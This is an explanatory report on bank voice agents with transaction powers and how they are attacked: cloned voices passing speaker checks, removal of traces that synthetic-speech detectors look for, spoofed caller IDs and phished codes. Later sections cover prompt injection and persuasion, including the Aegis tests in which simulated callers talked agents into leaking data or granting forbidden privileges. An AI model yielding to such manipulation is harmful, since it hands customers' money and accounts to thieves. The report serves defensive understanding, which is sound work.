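# Voice agents that can move money or change accounts, and how they can be deceived

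## What voice agents can do with money and accounts

A voice agent is software that converses in speech and can use other computer systems to act on what it hears. Banks have run automated telephone services for decades, but the older ones limited callers to a fixed menu of options. Newer agents run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. They accept requests in almost any wording and work out the steps to carry them out.

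Some of these agents now have transaction authority, meaning they can move money or change an account without a staff member carrying out the step. Even without a payment, a new phone number or email address on the account is enough to help a thief, because banks send warnings and security codes to the contact details they hold.

Companies were more cautious until recently. OpenAI trained the ChatGPT agent it launched in 2025 to refuse high-risk tasks such as banking and to ask before buying anything online, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s new agent is here to help you buy tuxedos*. In March 2026 the British bank Starling released an assistant that sets up transfers on request, and in November OpenAI gave its newer agents a wallet.

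### From a spoken request to a payment

Suppose a customer tells her bank's voice agent to "pay Anna 200 pounds". In the simpler of the two designs now in use, a speech recogniser first turns the sound into the most likely sequence of words, which may be wrong. "Fifteen" and "fifty" are easy to confuse on a bad line, and names are even harder to recognise because the rest of the sentence gives few clues about them.

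The words then go to the language model, together with the bank's standing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools. The list gives each tool's name, purpose and required fields. The model then produces either a reply to the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request to another program. Paying Anna would probably take two calls. The first searches the customer's saved payees for the name and returns the matches. If there are two Annas, the agent should ask the customer which one to pay. The second call sends the chosen payee, the amount and the currency to the payment tool.

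The model doesn't move money directly. It issues a tool call, and ordinary software checks that the fields make sense, attaches the customer's identity and passes the request to the payment system. Much of the security depends on this software. If the agent has no tool for adding a payee, a caller can't talk it into adding one. If the software takes the account number only from the authenticated session and never from the model's output, persuading the model to name a different account has no effect. OpenAI sells companies a product called Presence for running agents of this type. OpenAI says in its help pages that these agents reach business systems through tools with "scoped permissions", along with approval steps that define what the agent can do.

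The bank then runs its own checks, most of which are older than language models. They test whether the session is still valid, the account holds enough money, the payment is within the customer's limit, and the payment resembles known fraud. The law may also require a new proof of identity at this point. The checks use the payee, the amount, the device and the customer's history, but not the conversation, unless the bank has added a way to check it. A request from a deceived agent can therefore look the same as one the customer typed herself.

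If the request passes, the bank executes it. Britain's Faster Payments system and Brazil's Pix normally deliver the money within seconds at any hour, and the sender cannot simply reverse the payment. The payment system returns a result to the model, which writes a reply for a speech synthesiser to read out. Because the model generates it, the reply can be wrong about the amount, the payee or whether the payment went through, so the definitive record is the bank's ledger.

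### Words alone, or the whole sound

The chain above converts speech to text, passes it through a text model, and converts the output back to speech. Other models take in sound directly. They break audio into small numerical units, much as a text model breaks up sentences, and many produce speech the same way, without a written stage in between.

In the chained design, the recogniser passes only words to the model and drops hesitation, fear and sarcasm. It may also merge a second voice in the room into the same transcript, as though the customer had spoken every word. But the bank has a written record of exactly what the model acted on, and it can screen that text before the model receives it.

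A model that takes in sound directly keeps the tone, pace and background noise, and it can reply sooner because it doesn't wait for a transcript. A bank might use this, for example, to notice when a customer sounds as if somebody is coaching her. But it also gives an attacker more ways to influence the model, since every sound the microphone picks up goes into it. The bank's record is also less reliable, because any transcript it keeps comes from a separate program and may not match what the model responded to.

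Neither design establishes who is speaking. To do that, the builder must add speaker verification (a test of whether the voice matches a stored sample) or some other proof of identity.

Starling's assistant is at the far text end of this range. Voice prompts come through the keyboard of the customer's phone, according to a note to Starling Bank's *Starling launches UK’s first Agentic AI financial assistant* (2026). The difference from built-in voice recognition matters for deception, although The Next Web's *Starling launches an AI banking assistant that actually does things* (2026) calls it small in practice. With keyboard dictation, the words normally appear in a text box, where the customer can correct them before sending, and the assistant works from text alone. FStech's *Thousands of NatWest customers to soon have access to agentic financial assistant* reported that NatWest, another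 British bank, planned to experiment later in 2026 with a "voice-to-voice" service whose replies would have human-like empathy and inflection. That describes how the agent would sound, but not which of the two designs NatWest has in mind.

### Who may speak to the agent

Where a voice agent is deployed determines who can talk to it and what they have proved about their identity before the conversation starts.

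One kind of voice agent answers an institution's telephone, and anyone with the number can speak to it. Nobody has authenticated the caller when the call begins, and the displayed number proves little because callers can falsify it, so the agent or a system beside it has to establish identity during the call. OpenAI (2026) announced Presence in July and uses it on its own English-language support line, where the agent verifies callers, uses information from their accounts and takes approved actions. OpenAI reports that it resolves 75% of inbound issues without human help. Support for a software company differs from banking, and the Spanish bank BBVA, a design partner for Presence, is still only "exploring" voice support for everyday banking in Mexico, which does not amount to letting callers move money. The agent's powers depend on the company that deploys it, which decides what the agent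 may do, when it needs approval and when a person takes over.

An assistant inside a banking app starts from a better position. The customer has already logged in, so the people who can speak to it are the customer and anyone else who gets hold of the unlocked phone. Most of the banking products on the market follow this pattern:

- Starling's assistant for personal accounts creates "Spaces", which are pots within the customer's own account, sets up automatic transfers into them and organises bill payments. The business version, which the bank announced in Starling Bank's *Starling launches agentic AI assistant for business* (2026), can work out 20% of last month's earnings and set that sum aside for tax. Customers must opt in to either version. In neither announcement did the bank describe a confirmation step before a transfer.
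- Itaú, Brazil's largest private bank, lets customers make Pix transfers by typing, speaking or submitting an image, according to TrendWatching's *When your bank becomes something to talk to*.
- DBS, a bank based in Singapore, has extended assistants that carry out banking tasks to more than 10 million customers in Singapore, Hong Kong and Taiwan, TrendWatching also reports.
- NatWest's new tool, part of its Cora assistant, was due to reach 25,000 customers early in 2026. It answers questions about recent spending, and FStech mentions no power to pay.

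Even when the logged-in customer is genuine, the assistant may read material that someone else created. Starling's business customers can ask their assistant about suppliers' invoices, and the bank plans to have it extract information from receipts. An image that an Itaú customer submits may also have come from somebody else.

A personal agent works for one person and deals with many companies, so its owner sets the goal while websites, sellers and correspondents supply most of what it reads. The owner has logged in with the agent's provider, but the other parties generally haven't proved who they are to the agent. The agent uses the customer's credentials when it deals with a shop or bank, and some retailers and service providers ban such agents from their platforms (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

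Meta released its personal agent, Muse, in the United States in September 2026. Meta (2026) says that Muse can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate on its owner's behalf, and that it keeps working after the owner closes the app. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, so for now it is closer to a chat agent than a voice agent, although Meta plans to bring it to its AI glasses. Muse checks with its owner before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. A separate agent called Sentinel runs on the same machine and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Sentinel can allow an action, block it or refer it to the owner. Permissions can cover a single transaction, one service or a set period, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

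Meta's executives also told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex. Muse therefore lets previously authorised, lower-risk tasks go ahead without asking again. This is sensible, but somebody has to decide which tasks are low-risk before knowing what the agent will read while doing them.

Muse pays through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. At the more than a million businesses that accept Link, Muse uses the payment method its owner has saved in Link. Elsewhere, Stripe issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. Muse never sees its owner's card details or passwords, so a hostile website cannot trick it into revealing them. The website might still trick Muse into proposing the wrong purchase.

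OpenAI's rival product, Dots, fits the definition of a voice agent more closely, since users can call their agent as well as message it. According to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, any action that could affect a user's accounts or share information must first pass a check called auto-review. When a Dot has no assigned task, it looks for useful work with read-only access to its owner's apps. Dots could not buy anything until November, when OpenAI announced a payment system in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The wallet replaces the card number with a token and requires a security check for every purchase. OpenAI offered it first to American Pro subscribers.

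### Which powers do the most harm

"Access to the account" includes some powers that are much more serious than others. The table ranks each power by what a thief could gain if the agent misused it once.

| Power | What one wrongful use gives a thief |
|---|---|
| Reading a balance or past transactions | No money, but facts that help to pass an identity check or make a later scam convincing |
| Paying a known payee | Usually nothing, unless the thief controls that payee's account |
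| Adding a payee | A route out of the account, up to whatever the limits allow |
| Changing contact details | The bank's later warnings and security codes |
| Resetting access | The customer's place in every later check |

The actions in the last two rows move no money, but they rank highest because the damage can extend beyond one payment. For example, a thief who has changed the phone number on an account receives the alert that would otherwise warn the customer about a new payee. The order is only a rule of thumb, since a payment of 50,000 pounds to the wrong known payee does more harm than adding a new payee to an account with a daily limit of 100 pounds.

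Most of the features banks have announced rank low on this scale. Starling's transfers into Spaces rank below even a payment to a known payee, because the money stays with the customer. Its bill payments rank a step higher. Itaú's Pix transfers could rank higher still. Pix lets people pay a recipient using a phone number or email address, so an assistant that accepted new recipients would in effect add a payee and pay it in one step. None of these banks' announcements mentions changing contact details or resetting a password by conversation.

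That is only partly reassuring, because lost passwords and changed numbers are common reasons to call a company, so an agent on a support line will face pressure to handle them. With personal agents, the problem is access to email. Muse's owner can let it read email, or read and send it, and many companies email password-reset links. An agent with access to the inbox may therefore have the most dangerous power in the table, even though no bank granted it.

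Designers let agents read information more freely than they grant any other power. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists a setting under which ChatGPT asks before it reads an app's information or changes anything, and a looser one under which it reads without asking. The looser setting is reasonable for a calendar, but with a bank account or an inbox, it lets the agent read information that a criminal could use to commit fraud.

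### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication means checking that someone is who they say they are. Authorisation is the account holder's consent to a particular payment or class of payments. People confuse the two because one action often does both. In ChatGPT Wallet, Steele reports, the user reviews the items, learns the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The scan authenticates the user, and it also counts as consent, but only because the user has just seen what the purchase is. The same scan at the start of a session would confirm the user's identity but would not show what she wanted to buy.

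Consent can also be broad. When a Starling business customer tells the assistant to put aside a fifth of last month's earnings, she consents to a rule, and the assistant works out the amount. In June 2026 Visa and OpenAI described a broader form of consent, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). Users would set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements so that agents could eventually pay without a manual checkout each time. OpenAI expects its wallet to let users delegate more over time. The broader the consent, the more the agent has to judge what falls within it, and that judgement can be manipulated.

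An attacker can deceive an agent about who it is dealing with, what the rules are, or where an instruction came from. The simplest deception is false identity, where a stranger gets past authentication by calling the bank with stolen personal details or a cloned voice, and the agent serves them as the customer. The danger is greatest on the phone, where every caller starts out unverified.

Persuasion works on the agent's judgement, whether or not the speaker has lied about who he is. He pleads, argues or invents an emergency until the agent skips a check or applies a rule too loosely. Fraudsters have long used this technique, called social engineering, on bank clerks. Sellers can also use it on a personal agent that negotiates with them, without needing an account anywhere.

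An attacker who uses injected instructions may never speak to the agent. He plants words in an invoice, a web page or a recording, and the model treats them as an order. This works because the model receives the customer's request and the attacker's words as parts of the same input, and models do not reliably keep the two apart. The payment can go out without the customer's consent even if she logged in properly and every proof of identity is sound.

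## Voice as proof of identity

A caller's voice is an appealing proof of identity for an agent that answers a bank's phone, because the caller is already talking and has nothing to remember. AIB's *What is Voice ID?* invites customers of the Irish bank to say "My Voice is my Password" instead of answering security questions, and compares the voice to a fingerprint. But people's voices can be copied from videos, voicemail greetings and phone calls, and software can use a short recording to generate speech they never spoke.

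### How speaker verification works

A customer enrols by repeating a phrase. Software turns the recording into a voiceprint, a list of numbers that describes her voice, and the bank stores it. When somebody later calls and claims to be her, the software makes a second list from the caller's speech and measures how similar the two lists are.

In current systems a neural network produces these lists. Its developers train it on recordings of many people until two clips of the same person give similar lists and clips of different people give dissimilar ones. A common measure of similarity treats each list as an arrow in a space of many dimensions and takes the cosine of the angle between them. If *a* is the stored voiceprint and *b* the new one, the score is

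s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and near 0 when the voices have little in common. The bank accepts the caller if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Amazon's former product for call centres used a scale from 0 to 100, and each company had to set its own minimum, according to AWS's *AuthenticationConfiguration*.

No threshold separates people perfectly. A customer scores lower than usual when she has a cold or a bad line, and her sister may score quite high. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostors who get in, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine customers who fail. Raising the threshold reduces the first and increases the second. Researchers often sum up a system by its equal error rate, the error at the threshold where the two rates are the same. An equal error rate of zero is perfect, and 50% is no better than guessing.

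A bank would normally choose a stricter threshold than that, because customers who fail can try again or prove their identity some other way. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the American standards institute, set limits for biometrics in general. At most one in 10,000 comparisons with a stranger may produce a match, and NIST recommends that fewer than 5% of genuine users' attempts fail.

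### Why a clone can pass

The figure of one in 10,000 covers only what NIST calls "zero-effort" impostors, which on a voice system means strangers who speak in their own voices. A cloning program learns from recordings of the victim and produces new speech with the characteristics that the voiceprint describes. The score measures how alike two samples are, not whether a person or a loudspeaker made the sound.

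For *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026), Hong, Jiang and colleagues cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three freely available programs, using 20 minutes of real speech from each person. They tested the clones on a speaker-verification model with a threshold set to accept one stranger in 10,000. The model accepted 43%, 56% or 83% of the clones, depending on the program. The clones' average similarity scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.68, while two recordings of the same real person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. A threshold high enough to stop most of the better clones would therefore also reject many real customers.

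These rates may overstate what a thief could achieve by telephone. Hong and colleagues trained the verification model themselves rather than using a bank's, and the clones reached it as clean files. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* that the experiment did little to test the distortions of a physical channel. However, a thief needs less than 20 minutes of speech. One of the three programs can work from half a minute, although such clones might pass less often.

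Journalists have used cloned voices to pass banks' voice checks. In 2023 Joseph Cox, a reporter at Vice, uploaded five minutes of his own speech to a commercial cloning service and used the cloned voice to get into his Lloyds Bank account, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. The BBC reporter Shari Vahl, in *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, described doing the same at Santander and Halifax in late 2024, with a clone made from a radio interview. It worked first through studio speakers and then from an iPad at her kitchen table.

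Vahl called from her registered phone, so a thief would have had to steal it or spoof its number. The clone got her only through the first stage of phone banking, where a caller can obtain account information. Santander told her that it makes further checks depending on the request. The reporters tested only their own accounts, so the tests prove that a clone can pass but don't measure how often.

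### Detecting synthetic speech

Since a similarity score can't distinguish a person from a good copy, a bank can also test whether the sound is live human speech. A liveness check might ask the caller for a phrase that nobody could have recorded in advance. That stops a thief from replaying an old recording, but not from typing the phrase into a cloning program. A synthetic-speech detector looks for traces left by the software that generated the voice, many of them too faint for people to hear. AWS's *VoiceSpoofingRisk* describes a score that Amazon's product gave for the likelihood that a voice was fake, separate from the similarity score.

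Attackers can also try to evade the second test, which checks for synthetic speech. In 2023 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner, computer scientists at the University of Waterloo in Canada, identified the traces that reveal it and wrote a program to remove them. The university's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* reports a success rate of up to 99% within six attempts against the weaker systems. A single four-second attack on Amazon's stronger system succeeded 10% of the time, and the rate rose to more than 40% in under 30 seconds.

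Detectors also have trouble with speech from generators that weren't in their training data. Hong and colleagues' detector had an equal error rate of 0.83% on speech from the three cloning programs it was trained on, but 24.84% on speech from eight newer systems. The second test used only 326 clips, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a thirtyfold increase is too large to be due to chance. The detector had apparently learned features specific to those three programs and little about synthetic speech in general.

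Telephone calls compress speech, which removes some of the detail that detectors of synthetic speech rely on. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, found that a simple detector's error rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when the compression differed from that in its training audio. Internet calls also apply noise suppression and echo cancellation. Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RTCFake*, sent real and synthetic speech through seven services, including Zoom and WeChat, and tested detectors trained on eight existing public collections. Average equal error rates on the transmitted speech ranged from 34% to 49%, where 50% is chance. Training on matched recordings from before and after transmission lowered the rate to 6.8%.

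The test closest to a bank's situation comes from Microsoft. In *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025) had 80 people play honest customers and fraudsters in phone calls with call-centre agents. The participants chose among ten speech generators and used at least 16 types of phone. The calls produced 2,263 speech segments, about half of them cloned, and none had been used to train the detectors. When set to flag 1% of real speech as cloned, the best system overall caught 88.2% of the clones fed directly into the phone and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker.

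Newer detectors do much better on compressed audio, and ordinary telephone compression no longer looks like a serious obstacle for the best of them. In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested their own company's detector on ten public collections. The best known, ASVspoof 5, has 680,774 recordings and 16 kinds of attack. The detector's equal error rate there was 0.14%, and compression of the kind used on older mobile networks did not raise it. In *Speech DF Arena* (2025), a leaderboard run by academics, four rival commercial detectors had equal error rates between 0.38% and 0.79% on the same collection. The company has an interest in reporting good results, but it used complete public test sets whose labels it did not write, and its competitors' results are similar.

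Fakes are still harder to detect when they are played through a loudspeaker. In a collection of speech that researchers had replayed and re-recorded this way, the same detector caught 99.8% of the original fakes but only 57.6% of the replayed ones. Vahl also got into her accounts this way, with an iPad held to a phone. The detector did badly on short fakes too. In one collection, it caught only 4% of fakes when less than a tenth of the clip was synthetic, and it scored the rest as so clearly genuine that a different threshold would not have helped. A bank that scores a whole call at once could therefore miss a caller who used a cloned voice for a single sentence.

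Selvarajan and colleagues also say that their tests do not measure resistance to an attacker who adapts to the detector. The Waterloo researchers tested that kind of attack, but nobody has published a comparable one on the newest commercial systems over a real bank's phone line.

### What a flagged call is worth

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when clones are rare. For example, a bank might receive one million calls, 100 of them from voice clones, and use a detector that catches 95% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. The detector would flag 95 clones and 9,999 genuine calls, so only 0.94% of the 10,094 flagged calls would be fraudulent.

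The table repeats the sum with rates from the tests above, keeping the invented figure of 100 clones in a million calls.

| Rates used | Clones caught | Genuine callers flagged | Share of flags that are clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative: 95% caught, 1% false alarms | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Delgado and colleagues, clones fed into the phone | 88 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Delgado and colleagues, clones through a loudspeaker | 76 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
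| Selvarajan and colleagues, ASVspoof 5 | 100 | 1,600 | 5.9% |

Catching a few more clones hardly changes the last column, because false alarms far outnumber the clones caught. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.16% changes it considerably, but 16 of every 17 flagged callers would still be genuine.

A bank that refused every flagged call would turn away thousands of customers, some groups more often than others. In one collection, the detector that Selvarajan and colleagues tested flagged 22.3% of genuine Polish speech, but under 5% of genuine speech in each of the seven other languages. Some customers might be flagged every time they called.

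A flag still raises the chance that a call is fraudulent from one in 10,000 to about one in 106, which is ample reason to ask for stronger proof before changing anything. The flag is even more useful where fraud is more common. If all 100 clones are among 10,000 callers who want to add a payee or change a phone number, and the bank acts on the flag only for those requests, the illustrative detector still catches 95 clones but wrongly flags only 99 customers, so about half of the flagged calls are fraudulent.

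### Whether to keep voice login

NIST's guidelines ban voice as a biometric: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." They apply to people logging in to American government systems and don't bind private banks. NIST permits fingerprints and faces, so the ban reflects a judgement about voice in particular. Even for those biometrics, NIST requires an alternative for people who don't want to use them. It also requires a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key that holds a secret, so a login by voice alone would break the rules even without the ban.

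Suppliers disagree about whether to offer voice authentication. AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* gives 20 May 2026 as the end of support for Amazon's product. Amazon recommended that customers move to Pindrop, which also sells caller authentication, so the withdrawal doesn't mean Amazon had concluded that voice is unsafe. In Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*, the fraud consultant Simon Marchand blamed the withdrawal on too little investment and expertise. Three months later, Microsoft's *Use voice biometrics to authenticate for increased security* (2026) announced voice enrolment and verification for callers who speak to its AI agents, with one-time passwords as an optional addition. Making the passwords optional is worrying, because a company that leaves them out may be relying on the voice alone.

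Santander and Halifax both defended voice login after the BBC's test, saying it was more secure than asking customers for facts they know and was one of several layers of security. Santander also said it had seen no fraud resulting from voice ID, though a bank can only count the fraud it has traced to that cause. Kassis, who broke voice authentication systems, also considers them better than no additional security.

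They have a point, and the figures above give an idea of how strong it is. Suppose a system accepts 95% of genuine customers and one stranger in 10,000. A customer is then 9,500 times as likely to pass as a stranger who has her stolen details but no clone of her voice. But she would be only 1.1 to 2.2 times as likely to pass as the clones in Hong and colleagues' experiment, so the check would do very little to stop a thief who had made a clone.

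A poor match, or a flag from the detector, can trigger further checks. A good match might be enough to skip a question before the agent reads out branch opening hours or the status of a card delivery, but it should not be enough to let a caller add a payee or change the phone number on the account.

### Caller numbers, security questions and spoken codes

When voice is one of several identity checks, the protection is only as good as the other checks. On a telephone call, these are usually the caller's number, security questions and perhaps a code sent to the customer's phone.

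Internet telephone software lets callers choose which number the other side sees. Businesses use this legitimately to show their main office number. In *Is it really your bank calling?*, the British consumer group Which? describes calling a test phone in late 2022 while posing as 14 bank account providers. It displayed at least one genuine number for each of six providers, including HSBC, Lloyds and Santander. The other calls failed largely because telephone companies block fakes using a shared list of numbers that only receive calls.

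That list cannot protect a bank from someone who displays a customer's number, because customers do make calls from their phones. British rules that took effect in 2023 require networks to identify and block spoofed calls where technically feasible, which makes spoofing harder but not impossible. A thief can also persuade a mobile company to move a victim's number to a new SIM card, and then receive the victim's calls and texts.

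Calling the customer back is a stronger check than reading the caller ID display, because faking a number doesn't redirect calls made to it. A 2026 decision by Ray Lawley of Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, on a complaint about Santander's voice recognition, describes an adviser who tried this but couldn't reach the customer because she had switched off her landline. A callback would not stop a thief who had taken over the number, and it adds time to every call. But a voice agent could make one as easily as a member of staff.

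Security questions test knowledge that many people besides the customer may have. Criminals get birthdays and addresses from stolen databases and social media, and they also get answers by asking customers directly. Vahl mentions a woman who trusted a caller because he knew her recent transactions, which a thief can hear after passing a voice check.

A one-time code doesn't show who is reading it out, even though it is new each time and goes to the customer's own device. A thief starts a login or a call to the bank, which makes the bank send the customer a real code. He rings her, says he is from the bank's fraud department and asks her to read him the code, then gives it to the bank before it expires. NIST does not count any code that a person copies by hand as resistant to phishing, because nothing ties the code to the session in which the customer meant to use it. It also classes codes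 sent over the telephone network as "restricted", so an organisation that uses them has to offer an alternative and plan for their replacement.

Stealing a customer's code by phone used to require a persuasive person on every call. Criminal calling services such as ATHR now use software that poses as an organisation the victim trusts and asks for the code, so one operator can target many people at once. Banks make this easier when their own voice agents ask for spoken codes, because customers learn that reading a code to a machine is normal. Customers have no good way to tell the bank's machine from a criminal's. A bank can avoid the problem by having customers approve requests in its app, so they don't have to say anything secret aloud.

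Layers also help less when a thief can steal them all together. Friends Against Scams' *New AI voice cloning scam to look out for* reports findings by National Trading Standards, a consumer-protection body, that criminals in Britain made calls posing as "lifestyle surveys" to collect personal, health and financial details. They used what they gathered to clone the victims' voices and simulate their consent to direct debits, deceiving legitimate businesses and financial providers. A single call gave them both the victim's voice and personal details. Of the reported frauds, this comes closest to an attack on a bank's voice agent, because the clone impersonated the customer to an institution. National Trading Standards does not give the number of victims or the total loss.

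### Cloned voices that deceived people

In the largest recent cases, criminals used a cloned voice to deceive a person with the authority to pay, and no speaker verification was involved. In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp request for urgent help with a transaction abroad. It seemed to come from Carlo Messina, chief executive of Fideuram's parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. Someone who seemed to be a senior partner at a prominent law firm then phoned to confirm the instruction. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the callers had cloned the lawyer's voice (*AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say*, 2026).

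Molesini told his finance department to transfer a total of 95 million euros, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong. Fideuram soon noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities in several countries, and roughly 53 million euros was recovered. The sources put the sum still missing at about 36 million, which leaves some 6 million unexplained. The thieves had moved the rest through a network of accounts and into cryptocurrency. Both banks declined to comment. Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons, and is not under investigation.

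Reuters also describes a 2025 fraud in which criminals imitated an Italian minister's voice and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly a million euros. Moratti later got the money back.

At Fideuram the call seemed to be an independent check on the message because it came through another channel and in another person's voice, but the fraudsters controlled both the call and the message. Molesini could have made a real check by ringing the lawyer or Messina himself, on a number he already had. The same applies when a second caller, perhaps the customer's "accountant" or "solicitor", tells a bank's agent that a payment is genuine. Besides the voice, the fraud in Italy relied on an urgent story, the seniority of the people in it, and Molesini's power to make others pay.

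## Persuading an agent in conversation

An attacker without a cloned voice can still try a story like the one told at Fideuram on a voice agent. He talks to the agent in ordinary language and tries to persuade it to make a harmful tool call. He may claim to be a branch manager, describe a relative in hospital, or ask for a small sum first and larger ones later. He doesn't alter the audio, plant text in a document or break into any system.

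*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) separates three judgements an agent has to make before it acts on a request: who is asking, whether the evidence supports what they say, and whether the action is permitted. The paper is about agents that deceive other agents, but the distinction also applies to phone calls. Callers often persuade an agent by getting it to treat evidence for one of these judgements as evidence for another. A caller who can list the customer's recent transactions has given some evidence of identity, but not evidence that the rules allow a higher credit limit. Similarly, a caller's story about a sick father may be true without authorising a payment.

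### Why a model gives in

Voice agents are more likely to grant a caller's request because developers train language models to be helpful and companies use them to resolve calls without a person. The model's only information about the caller comes from the conversation and its tools. If a caller says that somebody stole her phone this morning, the model can only judge whether the story is plausible, and fraudsters choose plausible stories.

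Screening the caller's words for manipulation doesn't solve this. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that spotting a well-made attack is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. It compares an AI agent to a customer-service employee who can give refunds. Her employer gives her rules but expects customers to mislead her sometimes, and uses software to cap the refunds.

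Models also respond to some of the persuasion techniques that work on people. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran 126,000 conversations with three reasoning models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash). Classic principles of human influence made the models more likely to comply with requests they should have refused. The effects were much weaker than in the team's earlier study of older models, according to Wharton's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton. The experiment supports the general claim that these techniques can sway models, but it didn't measure how often they would lead an agent to make a payment, because the requests didn't involve bank accounts.

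### Agents and human clerks

Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* argues that models are far more gullible than people. A drive-through worker has instincts about tone and motive, knows from experience whom to trust, and can ask a manager. She also has an "interruption reflex", which makes her stop and think again when something feels wrong. The essay argues that models lack this reflex and tend to give an answer where a person would admit to being unsure. It gives the example of a Taco Bell ordering system that crashed when a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water, a request that a human worker would have laughed at.

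People compare less well on identity checks over the phone. Lee, Kaiser and colleagues at Princeton opened 50 prepaid accounts with five American mobile carriers, then called to move each number to a new SIM card. Their paper, *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, found that all five carriers used checks that an attacker could easily get around. One correct answer was enough, even if the caller had failed the other questions, according to Engadget's *Study finds five major US carriers vulnerable to SIM-swapping tactics* (2020). Much of the fault lay in the carriers' procedures, which even a careful clerk would have followed. The Schneier essay describes a stranger case, in which a man posing as a police officer phoned fast-food restaurants and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees.

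None of the tests described below put human clerks through the same calls, so they can't show whether clerks or agents are easier to fool. But a story that fools an agent is easier to reuse. Clerks differ, so a story that worked on one may fail on the next, whereas every caller to a bank's voice agent reaches the same model with the same instructions. A clerk who turns away a suspicious caller can also warn colleagues, while an agent starts each call with no memory of the last one unless the bank has built a way to share warnings.

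### Talking to simulated call centres

In *Aegis*, Li, Chen and Wei (2026) built voice agents for a simulated bank, an IT help desk and a logistics company. The agents ran on models that process audio directly, and they could call functions on databases of invented records. The bank's agent could check balances, transfer money, unfreeze accounts and request higher credit limits. The researchers tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, which also played the attacker through a speech synthesiser.

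The attacker had five goals: to get past the identity check, extract private data, gain privileges the caller shouldn't have, plant false information, or waste the agent's time. It played five characters for each goal, including an impatient customer, a helpless elderly person and someone pretending to work for the company. Each character made ten attempts at each goal, with up to ten turns per attempt, for a total of 250 attempts per model. GPT-4o also judged from the transcripts whether each attack had succeeded.

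The researchers ran every test in two set-ups. In one, the agent could read customer records itself ("direct"). In the other, it could only send queries to a program that stood between it and the records ("query-only"). The table gives the attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeeded) for the four goals that threaten an account.

| Model | Identity check bypassed, direct | Private data leaked, direct | Privileges gained, direct | Privileges gained, query-only | False data planted, direct | False data planted, query-only |
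|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 16.8% | 9.5% | 4.4% | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.6% | 18.4% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 8.4% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.2% | 21.2% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 11.2% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6% | 13.6% | 8.4% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.2% | 15.2% | 6.4% | 3.2% | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 18.0% | 27.8% | 27.8% | 14.8% | 18.8% | 15.2% |
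| Qwen2.5-Omni | 16.4% | 20.8% | 24.4% | 12.4% | 17.6% | 13.2% |

With query-only access, identity bypass and data leaks fell to zero on all seven models. This is probably because a program checked the caller's answers, so the caller couldn't persuade the model to accept one that was nearly right. The model also couldn't leak records it had never seen.

Privilege escalation fell too, but it remained possible on every model. In this attack, a caller who has already passed the identity check asks for something the rules forbid, such as a credit limit above what the bank would allow. The session is valid and the agent has a function that can make the change, so unless that function enforces the rule, only the model's judgement can prevent it. Planting false data became easier on five of the seven models.

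The attacker succeeded most often at wasting time. Depending on the model and set-up, he got the agent to do sums, tell jokes or answer general-knowledge questions in 37% to 72% of cases. This doesn't harm an account, but it shows how easily these agents strayed from their assigned task.

Several features of the experiment make its figures hard to apply to a real bank. For every goal except bypassing the identity check, the attacker started with valid login details. The bank agent had instructions never to refuse to help, which few banks would write. The function for raising credit limits also had a testing mode that could approve requests automatically, so some of the escalation may be due to that function rather than to the attacker persuading the model.

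The samples are also small. Each goal had 50 attempts per model, and five successes in 50 would be consistent with a true rate from about 4% to 21%. Most of the published rates are not multiples of 2%, as rates from 50 attempts should be, so they presumably include further runs or some averaging. The order of the models therefore means little, apart from the gap between the two Qwen models and the rest on privilege escalation.

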